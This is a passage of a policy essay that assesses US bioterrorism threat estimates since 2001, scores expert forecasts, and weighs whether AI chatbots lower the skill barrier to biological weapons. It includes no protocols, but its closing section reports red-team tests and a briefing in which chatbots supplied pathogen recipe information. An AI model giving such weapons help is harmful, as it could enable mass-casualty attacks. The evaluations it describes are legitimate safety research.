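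Even so, it can be sensible to plan for an extreme case, as Barrett grants in an otherwise critical article. Dark Winter's main practical lesson, that the country had too little vaccine, also holds at a lower transmission rate. *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon*, a more measured CDC study from later in 2001, started with only 100 infected people, one-thirtieth of Dark Winter's number. It assumed that officials responded with quarantine and vaccination after a month, and still estimated that they would need about nine million doses. Nunn was right on this point when he told Congress in July 2001 that "our lack of preparation is a real emergency".

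The exercise dealt much less with whether an attack would happen, but it did not present its assumptions on that subject as assumptions. In the script, *Dark Winter* (Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, 2001), a briefer tells the players that each smallpox patient had historically infected 13 to 20 others. According to one slide, anyone who had the virus would face "no major technical problems" in growing and spreading it. The players also learn that the police have caught an al-Qaida operative trying to buy Soviet germ weapons. These details make for a better exercise, but someone who sat through it could easily come away believing that terrorists were close to such an attack.

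The exercise was designed to test the response to an attack, but it seems to have become part of the case for expecting one. Participants briefed Vice President Dick Cheney and the national security adviser, and Barrett credits these briefings with winning support for the smallpox vaccination campaign. Leitenberg describes Cheney's office as the driving force behind the administration's emphasis on bioterrorism. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld also cited the exercise several times.

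O'Toole's group ran another smallpox exercise, Atlantic Storm, in January 2005. This time each early patient infected three people, and each later one infected 0.25 on average. The designers had evidently taken criticism of their earlier assumptions about spread seriously. O'Toole called the new scenario "very conservative", but it had an al-Qaida splinter group make a form of smallpox that, according to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme, the Soviet Union had neither wanted nor managed to develop.

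Asked to justify it, O'Toole and her co-designer Randall Larsen cited a once-secret Pentagon experiment. They said that about four people, only one of whom had any training in biology, had used commercial equipment to make a harmless imitation of anthrax. Leitenberg replied that the team had eight to ten members, including a microbiologist with a doctorate, and that four or five veteran weapons specialists checked their work. The Pentagon had wanted to learn whether it could detect such a laboratory, so it had chosen people who would succeed. If he is right, the experiment shows what experts can do with modest equipment, but it provides almost no evidence about amateurs working with smallpox.

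### High stakes and spreading technology

O'Toole and Frist could defend their alarm without claiming that terrorists were already capable. A contagious disease could kill far more people than any bomb short of a nuclear one, so even a small chance of an attack deserves attention. Leitenberg answered that malaria, tuberculosis and AIDS together killed about five million people every year, but this is a weak reply to an argument about rare catastrophes, which kill nobody in most years.

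Pandemic influenza is a good comparison for bioterrorism. It is also a rare catastrophe, but it had struck three times in the twentieth century. In the budget for fiscal 2006, the National Institutes of Health was to receive $1.76 billion for biodefense research and spend $120 million on influenza. Anyone who worried about bioterrorism because of the possible death toll should have worried at least as much about influenza. Anthony Fauci, who ran the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, said in February 2005 that a pandemic was the greater threat.

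Gerald Epstein, a security analyst, made a different argument to Congress that month. He argued that defences take years to build, so what terrorists can do today matters less than what they will be able to do when the defences are ready. Biotechnology was spreading fast, and he thought it would inevitably bring these weapons within terrorists' reach. Leitenberg replied only that "inevitably" could mean much longer than several years.

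That answer was too short, as even a sympathetic reader complained. In *Bioweapons* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2005), a review of Leitenberg's earlier book, Alan Pearson agreed that a major attack was unlikely and would remain so for some time. But he thought that Leitenberg drew trends from very few cases and largely ignored both the country's vulnerabilities and the scientific advances that might help attackers. He wrote that most public assessments made the opposite mistake, assuming that an attack was certain and then describing its worst consequences.

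Epstein's argument is a good reason to start preparing early. But it gives no date, so it would have justified the same alarm in 1985 or 2025, and it does not support O'Toole's 2005 claim that "the age of Bioterror is now". Danzig also blurred the distinction between an eventual threat and an imminent one in 2003, when he proposed that the government plan for large anthrax and smallpox attacks. He called these dangers "real, possibly imminent", but also said that most attacks in the near future would probably be lesser versions.

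### What officials could have known

Defenders of the officials say nobody in 2001 could have known what is known now, but how far that excuses the officials depends on when they spoke.

Before the anthrax letters, the evidence pointed to a small threat, and much of it was public. In the 1990s, researchers had published five databases of chemical and biological incidents. Most of the entries were hoaxes or threats, and one database counted a single death from chemical or biological terrorism in the United States in the whole century. Several respected specialists had explained how hard an attack would be, and Brian Jenkins, a terrorism researcher at RAND, had complained of "fact-free analysis". Yet the usual slogan was that an attack was a matter of when, not whether. People who repeated it were inflating the threat, regardless of what happened later.

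The charge of inflation is much harder to sustain after October 2001. An unknown sender had just carried out a deadly attack, and US forces had found an al-Qaida biological weapons effort that intelligence agencies had largely missed. In November 2002 BioWorld (2002) reported that the CIA believed Russia, Iraq, North Korea and France held undeclared samples of smallpox. Officials who took this at face value had reason to be alarmed. Critics who fault them because the sender was probably an American scientist, or because al-Qaida's laboratory had barely started work, are relying on hindsight.

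By 2005 officials had much less excuse for overstating the threat. The Kandahar papers were public, four countries had come off the list of state programmes, and many people assumed that the anthrax had come from a US laboratory. Some officials still overstated it. In July 2008 Jeffrey Runge of Homeland Security told Congress that the capability for a large biological attack was within terrorists' reach, and illustrated the "current biological threat environment" with a model of an attack on Providence, Rhode Island. That December a commission set up by Congress, though itself very worried about bioterrorism, accepted the intelligence agencies' view that terrorists' capabilities were "rudimentary", as Leitenberg pointed out.

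The claim that the threat was inflated is therefore strongest for the late 1990s and for the years after about 2004. It is weakest for late 2001 and 2002, when the government began much of its new spending and planned the smallpox vaccinations. But officials in those months could not claim they didn't know they needed a threat assessment. GAO had told them so in 1999, and they took more than six years to produce one.

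## What a quarter century without a mass-casualty attack shows

As far as anyone knows, no terrorist has killed large numbers of people with a biological weapon in the 25 years since the anthrax letters. The letters are still the deadliest biological attack in the United States in modern times, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. This record tests the forecasts officials made and puts an upper limit on how likely an attack could have been. It cannot show whether officials inflated the threat, because that depends on what they knew when they spoke.

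### Scoring the forecasts

Nobody can score a forecast properly unless it gives an event, a deadline and a probability, and many warnings from the period left out at least one.

In January 2005, Senator Frist warned of an "inevitable bio-terror attack", as quoted by Leitenberg, within ten years, in effect giving it a probability of 100%. He did not say how large the attack would be. If any attack counted, he was right, because in April 2013 a man in Mississippi mailed letters containing ricin to President Obama and a senator. But nobody died, and Frist's talk of an existential threat suggests he meant a catastrophe, in which case his forecast had failed by the end of January 2015.

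Senator Richard Lugar collected forecasts that are much easier to score. In late 2004 and early 2005 he sent a questionnaire to 132 experts on weapons proliferation and national security, and 85 replied. They included Sam Nunn, who had played the president in Dark Winter, and William Cohen, who had held up the bag of sugar on television. Lugar asked them to estimate the chance of "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities". *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reported a median answer of 10% and an average of 19.7% for the next five years, and a median of 20% and an average of 32.6% for the next ten. Four of the 79 people who answered the ten-year question put the chance at 97% or more, and three put it below 4%.

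No such attack happened. The four experts who were almost certain of one were badly wrong, but the median expert had put the chance of no attack at 80%. A December 2009 blog post on Arms Control Wonk (2009) wrongly treated such probabilities as firm predictions, joking that 2010 would have to be a terrible year for Lugar's five-year estimates to be valid.

Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) made a similar mistake in a more serious review, *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. They judged the experts' predictive ability poor and thought that nearly all good forecasters would have answered 10% or less. Yet they calculated that, given the experts' average five-year estimates, there was roughly an even chance of three five-year periods in a row without an attack. An outcome that had an even chance of happening does little to discredit the estimates.

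The experts' forecasts look worse when their answers about other weapons are included. Lugar had also asked about nuclear, chemical and radiological attacks, and put the combined chance of at least one attack in ten years as high as 70%. Booker and colleagues found that none of the attacks he asked about had happened, and they could not work out how he had reached 70%. If the figure was right, a decade without any attack had a 30% chance. This suggests the experts overestimated the risk, but one decade is too little evidence to prove it. Lugar had warned that his survey was not a scientific poll. Of 119 later documents that cited it, only 14 explicitly criticised its methods or results.

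The most famous forecast came in December 2008 from the congressional commission led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent. The commission said terrorists were "more likely than not" to use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013 unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency", and that the weapon was more likely to be biological than nuclear.

This forecast has a deadline and a rough probability, but the event it predicts is vague. Graham and Talent (2008) told senators in *Statement of Senator Bob Graham, Chairman, and Senator Jim Talent, Vice-Chairman* that chemical and radiological weapons also counted. According to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*, Henry Sokolski, one of the nine commissioners, said the forecast was based on a government estimate that would count a "single letter bomb that might kill one or several people".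 On an even looser reading, the ricin letters of 2013 fulfilled the forecast.

The condition at the start of the forecast makes it even harder to score, because if no attack came, the commission could say that the world had acted. The commission evidently did not think the world had done enough by January 2010, when it repeated the forecast (WMD Commission, 2010), but it never said how much action that would take. Leitenberg found an older conditional forecast in a 1961 magazine article, which predicted that nuclear, chemical, biological or radiological warfare would devastate the United States by 1980, "barring a miracle".

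If the commission did mean a mass-casualty attack, the outcome it considered more likely did not happen, but a forecaster who says "slightly more than 50%" should expect to be wrong almost half the time. A better criticism is that the commission's report, *World at Risk*, arguably did not substantiate the prediction, as *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* (2009) noted.

Others then made the forecast sound more certain than it was. *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* (Suk, Zmorzynska and colleagues, 2011) gave "more likely than not" as "very likely". Even the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which was accusing the commission of exaggeration, said the commission had called an attack that would transform life in the world's democracies "highly likely".

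The last of the ten-year windows closed in 2025. *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015), a short article in *Science*, reports a Delphi survey of 59 American experts, who answered anonymously, saw how the group had answered, and then answered again. They estimated the chance of a "large-scale biological weapons attack" within ten years. According to *Assessing the Biological Threat* (Boddie, 2015), a presentation to a meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention's members, the experts thought terrorists and other non-state attackers significantly more likely than states to use such weapons, but they still disagreed widely about the threat as a whole after the second round. Nobody carried out a large-scale attack, so the experts who had thought one very likely did badly. But opinions varied so much that some experts were bound to look right whatever happened.

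### What 25 quiet years can rule out

Each of these windows is short, so the whole period since 2001 is a stronger test. If the chance of an attack were 10% every year, each year would have a 90% chance of passing without one, and the chance of 25 such years in a row would be 0.9^25, or about 7%. The table gives the same calculation for other yearly chances, including those the forecasts imply if the risk is the same every year.

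| Yearly chance of an attack | Where the figure comes from | Chance of 25 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | Graham and Talent, if they meant a mass-casualty attack | 3% |
| 10% | Illustration | 7% |
| 5% | Illustration | 28% |
| 3.9% | Lugar's experts, ten-year average | 37% |
| 2.2% | Lugar's experts, ten-year median | 57% |
| 1% | Illustration | 78% |
| 0.1% | Illustration | 98% |

The 25 years without a mass-casualty attack are therefore strong evidence against a yearly chance of 10% or more, but they do little to distinguish between lower estimates. Someone who thought 10% and 1% equally plausible in 2001 should now be about 92% confident in the lower figure. Someone who thought 1% and 0.1% equally plausible should now be only 56% confident in the lower one. It would take about 300 years without an attack to cast as much doubt on a yearly chance of 1% as the past 25 years have cast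 on 11%.

The difference between the low estimates still matters a great deal, because a yearly chance of attack ten times as high means ten times as many expected deaths. For medicines that would save 10,000 people, BioShield's break-even point was about one attack in 300 years. At that rate, there would be a 92% chance of going 25 years without one, so the lack of an attack doesn't show whether BioShield was worth the money.

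In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, estimated the annual chance that a lone attacker or a group of up to five people would start an epidemic that killed more than 10,000 people. Assuming no more capable AI, he put it at 0.15%, with a range from 0.02% to 1.4%. The top of that range is 70 times the bottom, yet 25 years without such an epidemic would be unsurprising at either end, with a chance of 70% at the top and more than 99% at the bottom. Righetti cites the JASON group, the scientists who had doubted BioWatch, for the general point that checking predictions of rare events against the past reveals little about their accuracy.

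These calculations assume that the risk was the same every year, which is unlikely. It may have been highest in 2001, when al-Qaida had a base in Afghanistan, or it may have risen as biotechnology spread. The result also depends on what counts as an attack and when the count begins. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) counts 18 uses or possible uses of biological weapons by states between 1915 and 2000, or about 20% a year. But most of those came before the Biological Weapons Convention, from countries that have since given up their programmes. Applying that rate to terrorists today would be badly misleading, as would counting every letter containing ricin as a mass-casualty attack.

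### Why attacks have been so rare

The COVID-19 pandemic made the absence of a mass-casualty biological attack more puzzling. CTC Sentinel (2022) observed that terrorists might be expected to rush to acquire biological weapons after seeing how much damage a natural outbreak could do. Whether that absence will last depends on why they have not done so.

According to Righetti, the usual explanation is that the weapons are technically difficult to make and that, partly as a result, few people try. If so, most attempts should fail for technical reasons, and those that succeed should involve trained specialists. The best-known cases fit this pattern, since neither Aum Shinrikyo nor al-Qaida obtained a dangerous strain of anthrax, while the man the FBI blamed for the letters had worked with the bacterium for decades. But Leitenberg could list only four significant attempts by anyone other than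 a state. The remaining one was in 1984, when the Rajneeshees, a religious commune in Oregon, spread *Salmonella*, a common cause of food poisoning, to influence a local election. Hundreds fell ill but nobody died.

If difficulty explained why biological attacks are extremely rare, they should have become more common as more people acquired the skills, but they have not. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, Transformer reported. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the site that people with the skills do not necessarily want to use them for an attack.

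A lack of interest explains that pattern better, because it predicts few attempts even among people who could succeed. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, called it a "myth" that terrorists want biological weapons for mass-casualty attacks, and complained that policymakers had rarely analysed who the attackers would be. Most groups have good reasons to avoid these weapons. A group that wants recruits or political concessions may lose support if it spreads a disease, and the disease could also infect its own members. But Aum and al-Qaida did want to kill on a large scale, so the interest does exist, though it is rare.

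Terrorists' interest in biological weapons may depend on how difficult they are to use, as al-Zawahiri's memo about his enemies' warnings suggests. Easier methods will bring more attempts if terrorists avoid these weapons mainly because they expect to fail, but will change much less if they have no wish to kill people this way.

Attackers also have simpler ways to kill. Guns and explosives are easier to get, and their users can see whether they work. A group that cares mostly about the death toll should therefore give up on biological weapons once it finds something more reliable. Aum had more success with sarin, and al-Qaida with hijacked aircraft. This explanation works well for groups that would be satisfied with hundreds or thousands of deaths, but not for anyone who wants to kill millions, though few people seem to have wanted that.

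Police and intelligence services may also have stopped attacks. If so, there should be arrests, trials and captured laboratories, and there are a few. The invasion of Afghanistan ended al-Qaida's effort, and Righetti cites a 2018 plot in Cologne by a jihadist who had made ricin to put in a small bomb. His model assumes that the authorities would stop between a third and two thirds of plots, depending on the plotters' training.

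Disruption on that scale could hide a fairly high rate of attempts. Suppose each year had a 10% chance of a plot that would have succeeded if left alone, and the authorities stopped two thirds of these plots. The yearly chance of an attack would be 3.3%, and the chance of 25 years without one would be 43%. But there should also have been one or two foiled plots that were close to causing mass casualties, and none is publicly known. In 2009 Leitenberg knew of no public evidence that any international terrorist group had begun work on biological weapons since al-Qaida's effort ended. Governments may have kept some successes secret, though they usually like to announce them.

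The remaining possible explanation is luck, and the table shows that it would not have to be extraordinary. Even with a 5% chance of an attack each year, a country would have a better than one in four chance of going 25 years without one, if each year's risk were independent. If luck mattered a lot, there should be some near misses. The anthrax letters are the best candidate, since Leitenberg noted that they caused only a small fraction of the casualties they might have. Aum and al-Qaida failed long before they had a working weapon.

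The most plausible explanation is that few people want to kill with biological weapons, most of those who want mass casualties find easier means, and the groups that persisted lacked the skills. But nobody can say how much each factor contributes. Batalis counted fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, and said so few cases made it hard to tell whether a lack of knowledge is what holds people back.

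### Whether biodefense prevented attacks

Graham and Talent argued that a country able to respond quickly could deter terrorists, because an attack that kills few people would not achieve its purpose. If they were right, the absence of attacks could be a sign that the spending worked.

American biodefense could plausibly have held back attackers, but the record before 2001 and in other countries does not support that explanation. The United States had little civilian biodefense before 2001, and terrorists had not carried out a mass-casualty biological attack there either. Most other countries never built anything like BioShield or BioWatch, and they have had no such attack since. If American biodefense had been holding back capable attackers, some of them should have turned to less protected countries.

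Captured documents or interrogations could provide better evidence of deterrence if they showed that a group had dropped a biological plan because it knew about a vaccine stockpile. Another sign would be attackers switching from anthrax and smallpox, for which the United States holds medicines, to agents for which it has none. No evidence of either kind has come to light. Deterrence also requires attackers to know about the defences and believe they work, and by 2012 BioWatch was best known for its false alarms.

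The case is stronger for measures that limit access to pathogens. Pandora Report's *25 Years After 9/11* (2026) lists the Federal Select Agent Program among the changes that followed the 2001 anthrax letters. If the main danger comes from insiders, background checks and secure stocks could prevent an attack whether or not the expected response deters attackers.

But the record is too short to show that the new access rules have worked. GAO had counted one rogue insider in about 60 years. At that rate, there is a 66% chance of 25 years without another, even if the rules do nothing. The number of people with access also grew, which makes the absence of attacks slightly stronger evidence for the rules, but nobody knows by how much. Comparing attempted thefts or security breaches before and after the rules would give better evidence than counting attacks, because there would be more cases to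 compare. Even if the rules worked, that would not justify the rest of the spending, since very little of the money went to prevention.

### Old tools and new ones

The tools of biology were already improving quickly during the years without a mass-casualty attack. In 2008 Graham and Talent warned that laboratories would soon be able to make almost any virus whose DNA sequence was known. Such work did become easier, and no attack followed. This supports the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's argument that scientific progress alone is not a reason to exaggerate the threat, although the Center accepted that such progress might gradually bring biological weapons closer to terrorists' reach.

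For almost all of those years, however, an untrained person who got stuck in the laboratory could not ask a capable AI system for help. CGSR (2026), the summary of a biosecurity workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes the combination of AI and biology as a niche concern two years earlier that had since become central to the field. One participant compared the moment to computing in 1975, when mainframes still dominated and personal computers were just appearing.

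If attacks have been rare because hardly anyone wants to carry them out, they should stay rare even with better tools. But if the main obstacle has been difficulty, that may change, and a long run of failures with older tools is a poor guide to what people can do with better ones. For this reason, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives separate estimates for a future in which AI lets many non-experts make a virus.

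Too few years have passed since AI systems became widely available to distinguish a low risk of attack from a much higher one. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If the yearly risk is 1%, the chance of four years without a mass-casualty attack is 96%, and even if the yearly risk is 10%, the chance is 66%.

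## Why many long-serving biosecurity specialists distrust new alarms

AI will make biological attacks more likely if would-be attackers have mostly lacked knowledge that a chatbot can supply. Several people who have spent decades studying weapons programmes doubt that a lack of such knowledge was ever the main obstacle. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes this case at length in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (2026). She helps run the graduate programme in biodefense at George Mason University and has studied the Soviet, American and Iraqi weapons programmes in depth.

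She disputes the de-skilling claim, which is that a new technology lets untrained people do what used to require experts. She argues that analysts have made this claim about one innovation after another since the 1980s, including DNA synthesis, synthetic biology, the gene-editing tool CRISPR and now AI. In her account, lack of access to technology rarely held programmes back. They struggled to build practical skill, to fit the stages of the work together, and to adapt other people's methods to their own laboratories. She adds that exaggerated assessments lead to costly and ineffective programmes, citing several biosecurity projects begun after 11 September 2001.

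She does not name the projects. BioWatch is an obvious candidate, since it was expensive and nobody could say how well it worked. But the government built it in response to a recent deadly attack, not because a new tool had made biology easy. It shows what can go wrong when officials act in alarm, whether or not the alarm is about de-skilling.

### Factories with full instructions

Her main evidence comes from the Soviet Union, where a Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and a smallpox weapon for other sites to produce. Those sites received detailed protocols and samples of the microbes, but their staff could not make either weapon until the designers came to help.

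The Stepnogorsk plant in Kazakhstan took five years to produce the anthrax weapon. Its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the Russian institute came to work alongside them. Adapting the protocol to the plant's equipment, workforce and local conditions took three more years of experiments, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

The workers at Stepnogorsk had far more than an AI system could give a terrorist: complete instructions, the right microbe, a purpose-built plant and the backing of a state. If written knowledge were enough, they should have succeeded quickly, but they did not.

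The case has limits, though, because the Soviet Union wanted to supply its armed forces and a terrorist may need much less. Whoever sent the anthrax letters did not need a factory. The delay also eased once the staff could question visiting colleagues, whose help was enough where the documents had not been. An AI system can answer questions too, so the Soviet cases leave open whether it would be more like the visitors or the documents.

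### Can a chatbot replace an experienced colleague?

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks AI advice would resemble written documents. It comes in words, and a beginner may not know enough to notice a wrong answer. Even correct advice has to be adapted to the water, equipment and skills at hand.

She also thinks analysts define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as a set of tips that nobody has yet written down. She describes three kinds that are harder to pass on:

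- **Personal knowledge** belongs to one person and comes from years of practice. A technician may not realise that an experiment depends on something she does by habit, so she cannot describe it. A newcomer picks it up by working beside her for a long time.
- **Communal knowledge** belongs to a team, and no single member has all of it. It tends to disappear when the team splits up, much as a restaurant can keep its recipes, lose half its cooks and serve worse food.
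- **Organisational knowledge** lies in an institution's habits and in how it divides up work.

Secret programmes have particular trouble building all three. Most start with little relevant expertise, and the ways they manage staff to avoid detection make it harder for people to learn from each other.

In October 2026, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, researchers at SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI systems for biological risks, replied to this kind of argument in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They object that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They accept that the need for expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but believe the simplest route to causing harm needs only basic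 laboratory skills.

Both sides use some of the same facts. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, by Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, mentions amateur biologists in Manchester who found that even handling small amounts of liquid accurately was an art. The experienced ones said it had taken them weeks to learn. The paper presents this as an obstacle, but Jia and colleagues would call a few weeks a short time, and it surely is for someone determined enough to plan a mass killing.

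The two sides also draw different lessons from iGEM, a yearly competition in which student teams engineer living cells. Jia and colleagues point to its 7,500 competitors, some still at school, as a sign that many people can acquire laboratory skills. Jefferson and her co-authors report that senior academics guided the teams closely, that experiments failed repeatedly, and that one student who had hoped to do some laboratory work gave it up after a few weeks because there was no time to learn the basics.

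The disagreement is mostly about which skills an attacker needs. Tacit knowledge is a high barrier if an attack requires a team with expert judgement, but not if basic skills are enough. Neither side can settle this by publicly describing in detail how an attack would be carried out, because the description would be dangerous.

### Looking at one stage of many

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also objects that most assessments cover only whether a technology would help someone design or obtain a dangerous microbe. Turning a microbe into a weapon takes several more stages, each requiring different skills, and a failure at any of them can ruin the earlier work. Even the American and Soviet programmes sometimes lost material at intermediate stages.

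This matters because the chances at each stage multiply. Suppose an attack has six stages and a group has a 50% chance of getting through each one. Its chance of completing all six is 0.5^6, or about 1.6%. The table shows how different kinds of help would change this chance.

| Help from a new tool | Chance of completing all six stages |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6% |
| One stage becomes certain to succeed | 3.1% |
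| Every stage rises from 50% to 70% | 11.8% |

Completely mastering one stage only doubles the group's chances, which supports her complaint. But modest help at every stage raises them more than sevenfold. Earlier technologies such as DNA synthesis mainly helped with one stage, whereas a chatbot will answer questions about any of them. A study of a single stage could therefore underestimate AI's effect as easily as exaggerate it.

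### Synthetic biology and CRISPR

Some of the first predictions that biology would become easy came from scientists who wanted it to. Synthetic biology, a field that emerged around 2000, aims to let people engineer living things from standard parts. In 2003 Rob Carlson, one of its early advocates, wrote that the home molecular laboratory was not far off. Drew Endy, another leading figure, wanted to hide biological detail so that engineers could work without mastering all of it.

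Security experts then accepted the scientists' claims. In 2009 the political scientists Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye called the field "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* traces that phrase directly to the way Endy and others promoted their work, and argues that the scientists' promises and the fear of bioterrorism after 2001 reinforced each other. The experts who seemed to support the warnings were describing what they hoped to build, often while seeking money to build it.

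Actual progress was slower. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris found in 2014 that professional laboratories were still struggling with every step of the process. They also cite Kathleen Vogel, who studies how governments assess biological weapons. She interviewed the scientists who had assembled poliovirus from ordered DNA in 2002 and found that a crucial step depended on craft skill, and that the published instructions did not indicate how difficult it was.

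Participants at a workshop the three researchers held noted that the promise and the danger of synthetic biology are both greater if it really removes the need for tacit knowledge. Anyone who advertises a tool as usable by everybody therefore has to accept that terrorists could use it too. The same reasoning applies to AI companies that advertise their systems as expert laboratory assistants.

Tara O'Toole is a direct link between this round and the surge. She led the design of Dark Winter, the 2001 smallpox exercise. In 2011, as a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, she told a Senate committee that the procedures for altering and building viruses would "inexorably become simpler and more available". She was partly right. According to Transformer, in 2017 scientists used ordered DNA to build horsepox, a relative of smallpox that does not harm people. But they were professional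 researchers, not amateurs.

CRISPR, which made gene editing much easier, set off the next round of warnings. *Fostering responsible research with genome editing technologies* cites a 2016 US intelligence assessment for the concern that people might use gene editing to develop weapons of mass destruction. In *Gene editing using CRISPR/Cas9*, DiEuliis and Giordano (2017) agreed with other researchers that the tool was not in itself a threat, but added that any tool this powerful carries some risk. *Assessing Security Implications of Genome Editing* describes a workshop on the security implications that science academies from Europe, the United States and elsewhere held in Germany in October 2017.

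Some risk assessments have covered the obstacles that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says analysts ignore. In 2016 the US Defense Department and other agencies asked the National Academies how to judge the risks of synthetic biology. According to *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies*, the resulting framework helped analysts identify bottlenecks and barriers, and track advances that might remove them. Ouagrham-Gormley's account of one exaggerated story repeated since the 1980s fits the early claims about synthetic biology better than it fits this later work.

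Vogel (2013), in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*, tries to explain why official assessments go wrong. She compares the Soviet anthrax programme, the mobile weapons laboratories that US officials wrongly believed Iraq had, and two experiments in building viruses from DNA. She argues that social factors, from the habits of individual laboratories to national politics, have shaped American assessments since the 1990s. On this view, better intelligence alone would not prevent such errors.

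### What exactly the sceptics doubt

People who distrust warnings about AI do so for different reasons. Some think the risk is low, some think nobody has shown that it is high, and some think the proposed remedies will not work as intended.

Al Mauroni, who has worked on US military chemical and biological defence for 40 years, calls AI-assisted bioterrorism a "remote chance" in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* and describes Leitenberg's 2005 critique as "still pertinent today". He grants that an AI system without safeguards could help with some of the laboratory work, but thinks large obstacles would remain before and after that work. He also asks why an angry loner wouldn't just buy a rifle, and challenges readers to name a terrorist group that wants a biological weapon. But he makes his case easier by asking readers to assume that the loner "isn't Bruce Ivins", the same exception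 that Leitenberg made.

Vogel takes a milder version of the same position in *AI and bio threat assessments*, writing that AI could become a concern for weapons development but that the possibility "remains distant".

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's complaint is mainly about evidence. She wants researchers to watch scientists use AI in real experiments and record what it helps with, where it fails and how the scientists cope. She says explicitly that she is not calling AI harmless. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris likewise wrote about synthetic biology that they were "not arguing that there is no threat". People who hold this view should become more worried if a well-run trial shows that AI helps novices a great deal. Mauroni might not, since he also doubts that many people want to make such weapons.

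In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) worry mainly about the response to warnings about AI. April Arnold has worked on arms control and non-proliferation for 15 years. She and Mauroni accept that concerns about AI "may be valid", but fear that imagined attacks will distract the government from weapons that already exist, such as the chemical agent Russia is using in Ukraine. Funding for the Pentagon's chemical and biological defence has been roughly flat for 20 years, so money spent on each new hypothetical threat leaves less for the others. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who also worries about the response, would rather strengthen export controls and add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention than start by regulating AI, because regulation could hold back useful medical research.

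People can think a remedy is misdirected and still be very worried. Mauroni quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. They argue that AI companies concentrate on a lone terrorist making a virus and neglect states, organised groups and chemical weapons, and they want the companies to guard against these dangers too. Nelson also compared AI systems' current safeguards to "a flimsy wooden fence" in The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026).

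### How far the surge explains the doubt

Some of these specialists say they became sceptical because they had watched the spending after 2001, but for others that link is only an inference.

| Who | Main doubt about AI | Link to the surge |
|---|---|---|
| Ben Ouagrham-Gormley | The evidence is weak | Stated, in one sentence that names no project |
| Mauroni | The risk is low | Stated, by applying Leitenberg's critique to AI |
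| Arnold and Mauroni | The remedy will misfire | Stated: speculative scenarios took over after 2001 and are doing so again |
| Vogel | The danger is distant | Inferred from her earlier book |
| Steph Batalis, in Transformer | The evidence is weak | None stated |

Arnold and Mauroni draw the closest parallel with current warnings about AI. They recall that after 2001, people from neighbouring fields with untested scenarios drowned out the specialists in unconventional weapons. They think the same thing is happening now, when the government has closed or shrunk many of the offices where such specialists worked. Both are specialists themselves and so have an interest in this account, though they may still be right.

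A link between the spending after 2001 and distrust of new alarms is plausible in Vogel's case. *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2015), a notice from Carnegie Corporation, one of her funders, describes her book as dealing with fears of biological attack and the research and planning they prompted in the US government. But her essay on AI does not mention the spending.

Three people linking the distrust to the spending surge is limited evidence for a claim about a whole profession. The surge may not be the main source of the distrust. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument rests mostly on what happened inside Soviet weapons plants, and it would be just as strong if all the money after 2001 had been spent well.

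### Veterans who now warn

Others with similar experience have reached the opposite conclusion. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, took a small black box to a White House briefing. It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that might cause a pandemic if assembled correctly. A chatbot had supplied the recipe, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024).

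The New York Times reports that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used ChatGPT to help prepare the unassembled pieces and that a colleague carried the box in. But Hiebert, in *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What’s the Real Risk?*, says the chatbot was Anthropic's Claude.

Hiebert also concludes that the briefing "confirmed" that anyone with an internet connection could now conceivably make a weapon of mass destruction, but it did not. If the Times is right, an expert had asked the questions and could judge the answers, and nobody assembled anything. The box was better evidence than the bag of sugar William Cohen held up on television in 1997, because it showed what an existing system would tell a user. But it did not show what an untrained person could do with the information.

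*Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande* (Casagrande, 2023) is more persuasive than his prop. It describes tests that his company, Gryphon Scientific, ran for AI developers. His staff wrote several dozen questions covering every stage from choosing a microbe to carrying out an attack, which partly addresses the complaint about assessments that look at only one stage. They asked each question at least ten times. The systems often made mistakes but answered almost every question correctly at least some of the time.

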